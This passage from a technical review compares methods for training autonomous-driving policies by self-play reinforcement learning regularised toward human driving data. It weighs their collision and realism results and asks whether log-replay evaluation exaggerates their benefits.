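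According to the paper, its policies keep their lead over SMART on these scenes by the same margins, but they no longer lead on at-fault collisions, where SMART's rate is 2.7%. SMART is far behind on the overall score, since it reached its goal without a failure in 43% of runs, compared with 93% for the 30-minute policy.

### Earlier combinations of reward and imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from researchers at Waymo and Google, had combined human driving data with a reward on a much larger scale, using over 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving in San Francisco. The reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and the penalty grew as the car got closer. The training objective also raised the probability of the actions that human drivers took in the recorded situations. All other traffic replayed its recorded movements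 in both training and testing.

On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined policy collided or left the road in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the best imitation-only method and 4.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Across all scenes, however, it failed slightly more often than the best imitation policy (2.8% against 2.5%) and covered less of the route (88% against 97%).

Human data did not remove the need to design the reward. Lu and colleagues found that their distance-based penalties worked better than a plain −1 for each failure, and that performance depended on the balance between the two penalties and on the weight given to imitation. A small progress reward made the car drive further with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe.

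Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, introduced most of the 2026 method under the name human-regularised PPO. They also cloned 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the same divergence, with a weight of 0.06. Their reward was even simpler, giving 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared, so it could no longer earn the reward.

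In 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed drivers, the penalty cut collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of goals reached from 67% to 76%, but road departures rose from 7.0% to 9.3%. The recorded actions were a likely cause, because replaying them took cars off the road in more than 12% of cases. The policy learned not to copy most of these errors, but it left the road more often as the penalty's weight increased.

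The 2024 and 2026 experiments used the same amount of human driving data, so the large drop in collisions between them must have other causes. The 2024 policies trained on only 200 scenes in the slow simulator Nocturne, and they were still improving when training stopped. The 2026 map-count results suggest that much of the drop came from training on 250 times as many scenes.

### Anchoring to a large model

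*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a version of SMART trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes. The anchor receives the whole scene as input, while the policy receives only what is near its own car. The policy is about 50 times smaller and simulates traffic about ten times faster.

SPACeR also reverses the divergence, using D(π‖τ) instead of the 2026 formula's D(τ‖π). Suppose human drivers brake hard in some situation 0.1% of the time, but the policy does so half the time. The 2026 formula gives a divergence of 0.7, while SPACeR's gives 2.8. If the human and policy probabilities are swapped, the two divergences swap as well. The 2026 formula therefore penalizes a policy less for taking actions that people rarely take, while SPACeR's penalizes it less for picking one human habit and dropping the others.

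SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for human-regularised PPO, which Chang and colleagues retrained using a policy cloned from the full Waymo training set. The large model scored 0.766. For pedestrians and cyclists, the gain over plain self-play was bigger, from 0.648 to 0.729. The rules for walking are less clear than those for keeping to a lane, so this supports using human data where a reward is hard to write.

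With the divergence penalty, even the goal reward was unnecessary. A policy with a goal reward scored 0.73, and one with only the penalties for colliding and leaving the road scored 0.74. Removing the goal reward also removes the incentive to hurry. Training without a goal suits background traffic, which only has to go somewhere plausible, but a car with passengers has to reach a particular place.

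| Method | Human driving data | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | Over 100,000 miles | Penalties for being close to vehicles or the road edge |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024 | 30 minutes | +1 for the goal |
| Chang and colleagues, 2025 | About 500,000 scenes | −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road; goal reward optional |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026 | 30 minutes, plus starts and goals from 50,000 scenes | +1 for the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road |

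The anchor does not have to drive well. When Chang and colleagues tried a reference model a tenth of the size, it scored only 0.636 for realism, but the policy trained with it scored 0.732. In the 2026 study, the clone's success rate in replay rose from 37% with 30 minutes of data to 67% with 30 hours, yet the final policies were about equally safe on ordinary scenes. Even ten minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions on the hardest scenes from 4.9% to 3.0%.

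### Does replay exaggerate the benefit?

The human drivers in the recordings almost never crashed, so a policy that follows the same path as the human driver at the same pace will also avoid the replayed cars. The anchor brings the policy closer to the human path and pace, so it should reduce collisions in replay even if the policy has not learned to deal with other drivers.

The test with IDM cars, which can brake, suggests that this accounts for some of the gain. For policies trained on 50,000 scenes and tested on the hardest ones, 30 minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by 47% in replay but only 26% among IDM cars. With three hours of data, the collision rate among IDM cars was 3.6%, almost the same as the 3.8% without any. Only 30 hours of data greatly reduced collisions in both kinds of traffic, to 2.1% in replay and 2.2% with IDM. The differences among IDM cars are also uncertain,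 because the error estimates seem to treat ten runs of each of the 200 scenes as 2,000 independent tests.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly among replayed cars. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, fewer than any self-play policy, but in 0.8–1.2% of cases when driving among copies of themselves. A policy that rarely collides in replay can therefore drive worse among cars that react.

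Replay can also make a policy look worse than it is. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their combined policy and found that in 15 of them, a replayed vehicle had hit the policy's car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Such collisions accounted for only 6 of 40 failures of the imitation policy. Replay therefore favours policies that stay close to the recording. The comparison between self-play with and without human data depends heavily on the use of replay.

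Wei and colleagues independently tested a modified version of the method in more varied traffic. They further trained their self-play policy, which already used an engineered reward, with a penalty for diverging from a cloned policy. On BehaviorBench's Interactive set, its average score was no higher than after the same amount of ordinary self-play. On the Random set, it averaged 69.9, compared with 68.2 for ordinary self-play.

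The effect of the human data was inconsistent across kinds of traffic. On the Interactive set, the human data lowered the score among IDM cars from 50.9 to 44.9 and raised it in replay from 53.5 to 55.7. On the Random set, it raised the score among IDM cars and lowered it in replay. An anchor added so late may have less effect than one present from the start, and the engineered reward already covered comfort and lane keeping. The test gives little reason to expect a large gain from adding human data to a well-trained policy of this kind.

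### What the designer still has to choose

Cornelisse and colleagues write that they reached their results "without reward engineering or domain randomization techniques". They wrote no reward terms for speed, following distance or courtesy, but they still had to choose the recordings, how to convert them into actions, and the direction and weight of the divergence.

The regularisation weight can matter a great deal. In SPACeR's tests of human-regularised PPO, weights above 0.01 made training unstable, and realism rose by only 0.006 over plain self-play. In the 2026 study, which used a weight of 0.075, realism rose by 0.045. The two studies also differ in their action choices and length of training, so the weight may not explain the whole difference. SPACeR's policies choose from 200 short movements taken from recorded driving, which may already have made plain self-play look more human.

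Still, one weight is much easier to tune than ten reward terms. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* used the same value, 0.08, for every pair of cities. Its Singapore results also support the main claim on different data. Policies trained there by self-play from scratch with the three-indicator reward reached nearly all their goals, but their realism levelled off well below that of the policies with an anchor.

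These results don't show that human data works better than a carefully tuned reward. The 2026 study compares its policies with self-play on the same minimal reward and with SMART, but not with a policy trained on an engineered reward. TerraZero, trained with an engineered reward and no human demonstrations, scored 0.740 for realism on Waymo scenes, although that test also included pedestrians and cyclists and used a different simulator. The 2026 study also doesn't test whether a discount factor closer to 1 would have removed much of the hurry without human data.

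A policy also can't learn a rule from human data if the rule depends on something the policy doesn't observe. The policies in the 2026 study, for example, don't observe traffic lights, so the clone had no input that explained why the recorded drivers stopped at red lights. Lu and colleagues' policy did observe the lights, and it learned to obey them mostly from imitation, with no reward for doing so. Only one of the 40 failures they examined came from running a red light.

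Cornelisse and Vinitsky themselves doubted in 2024 that the divergence penalty could make up for everything missing from the reward. The penalty treats all departures from human driving alike, whether the policy brakes a little late or fails to give way. A reward term can give one kind of departure more weight.

Finally, the anchor carries the habits of the recorded drivers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, self-play on Boston's map could correct the Singapore clone's habit of keeping left, because keeping left there led to crashes and missed goals.

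A custom about who goes first at a left turn is harder to correct, because copies that share it don't crash. The penalty preserves the custom, which helps where local drivers share it but could cause a crash elsewhere. Wang and colleagues list such differences in driving culture as a limitation of their method. The 2026 study could not have detected them, because its anchor and test scenes came from the same Waymo dataset.
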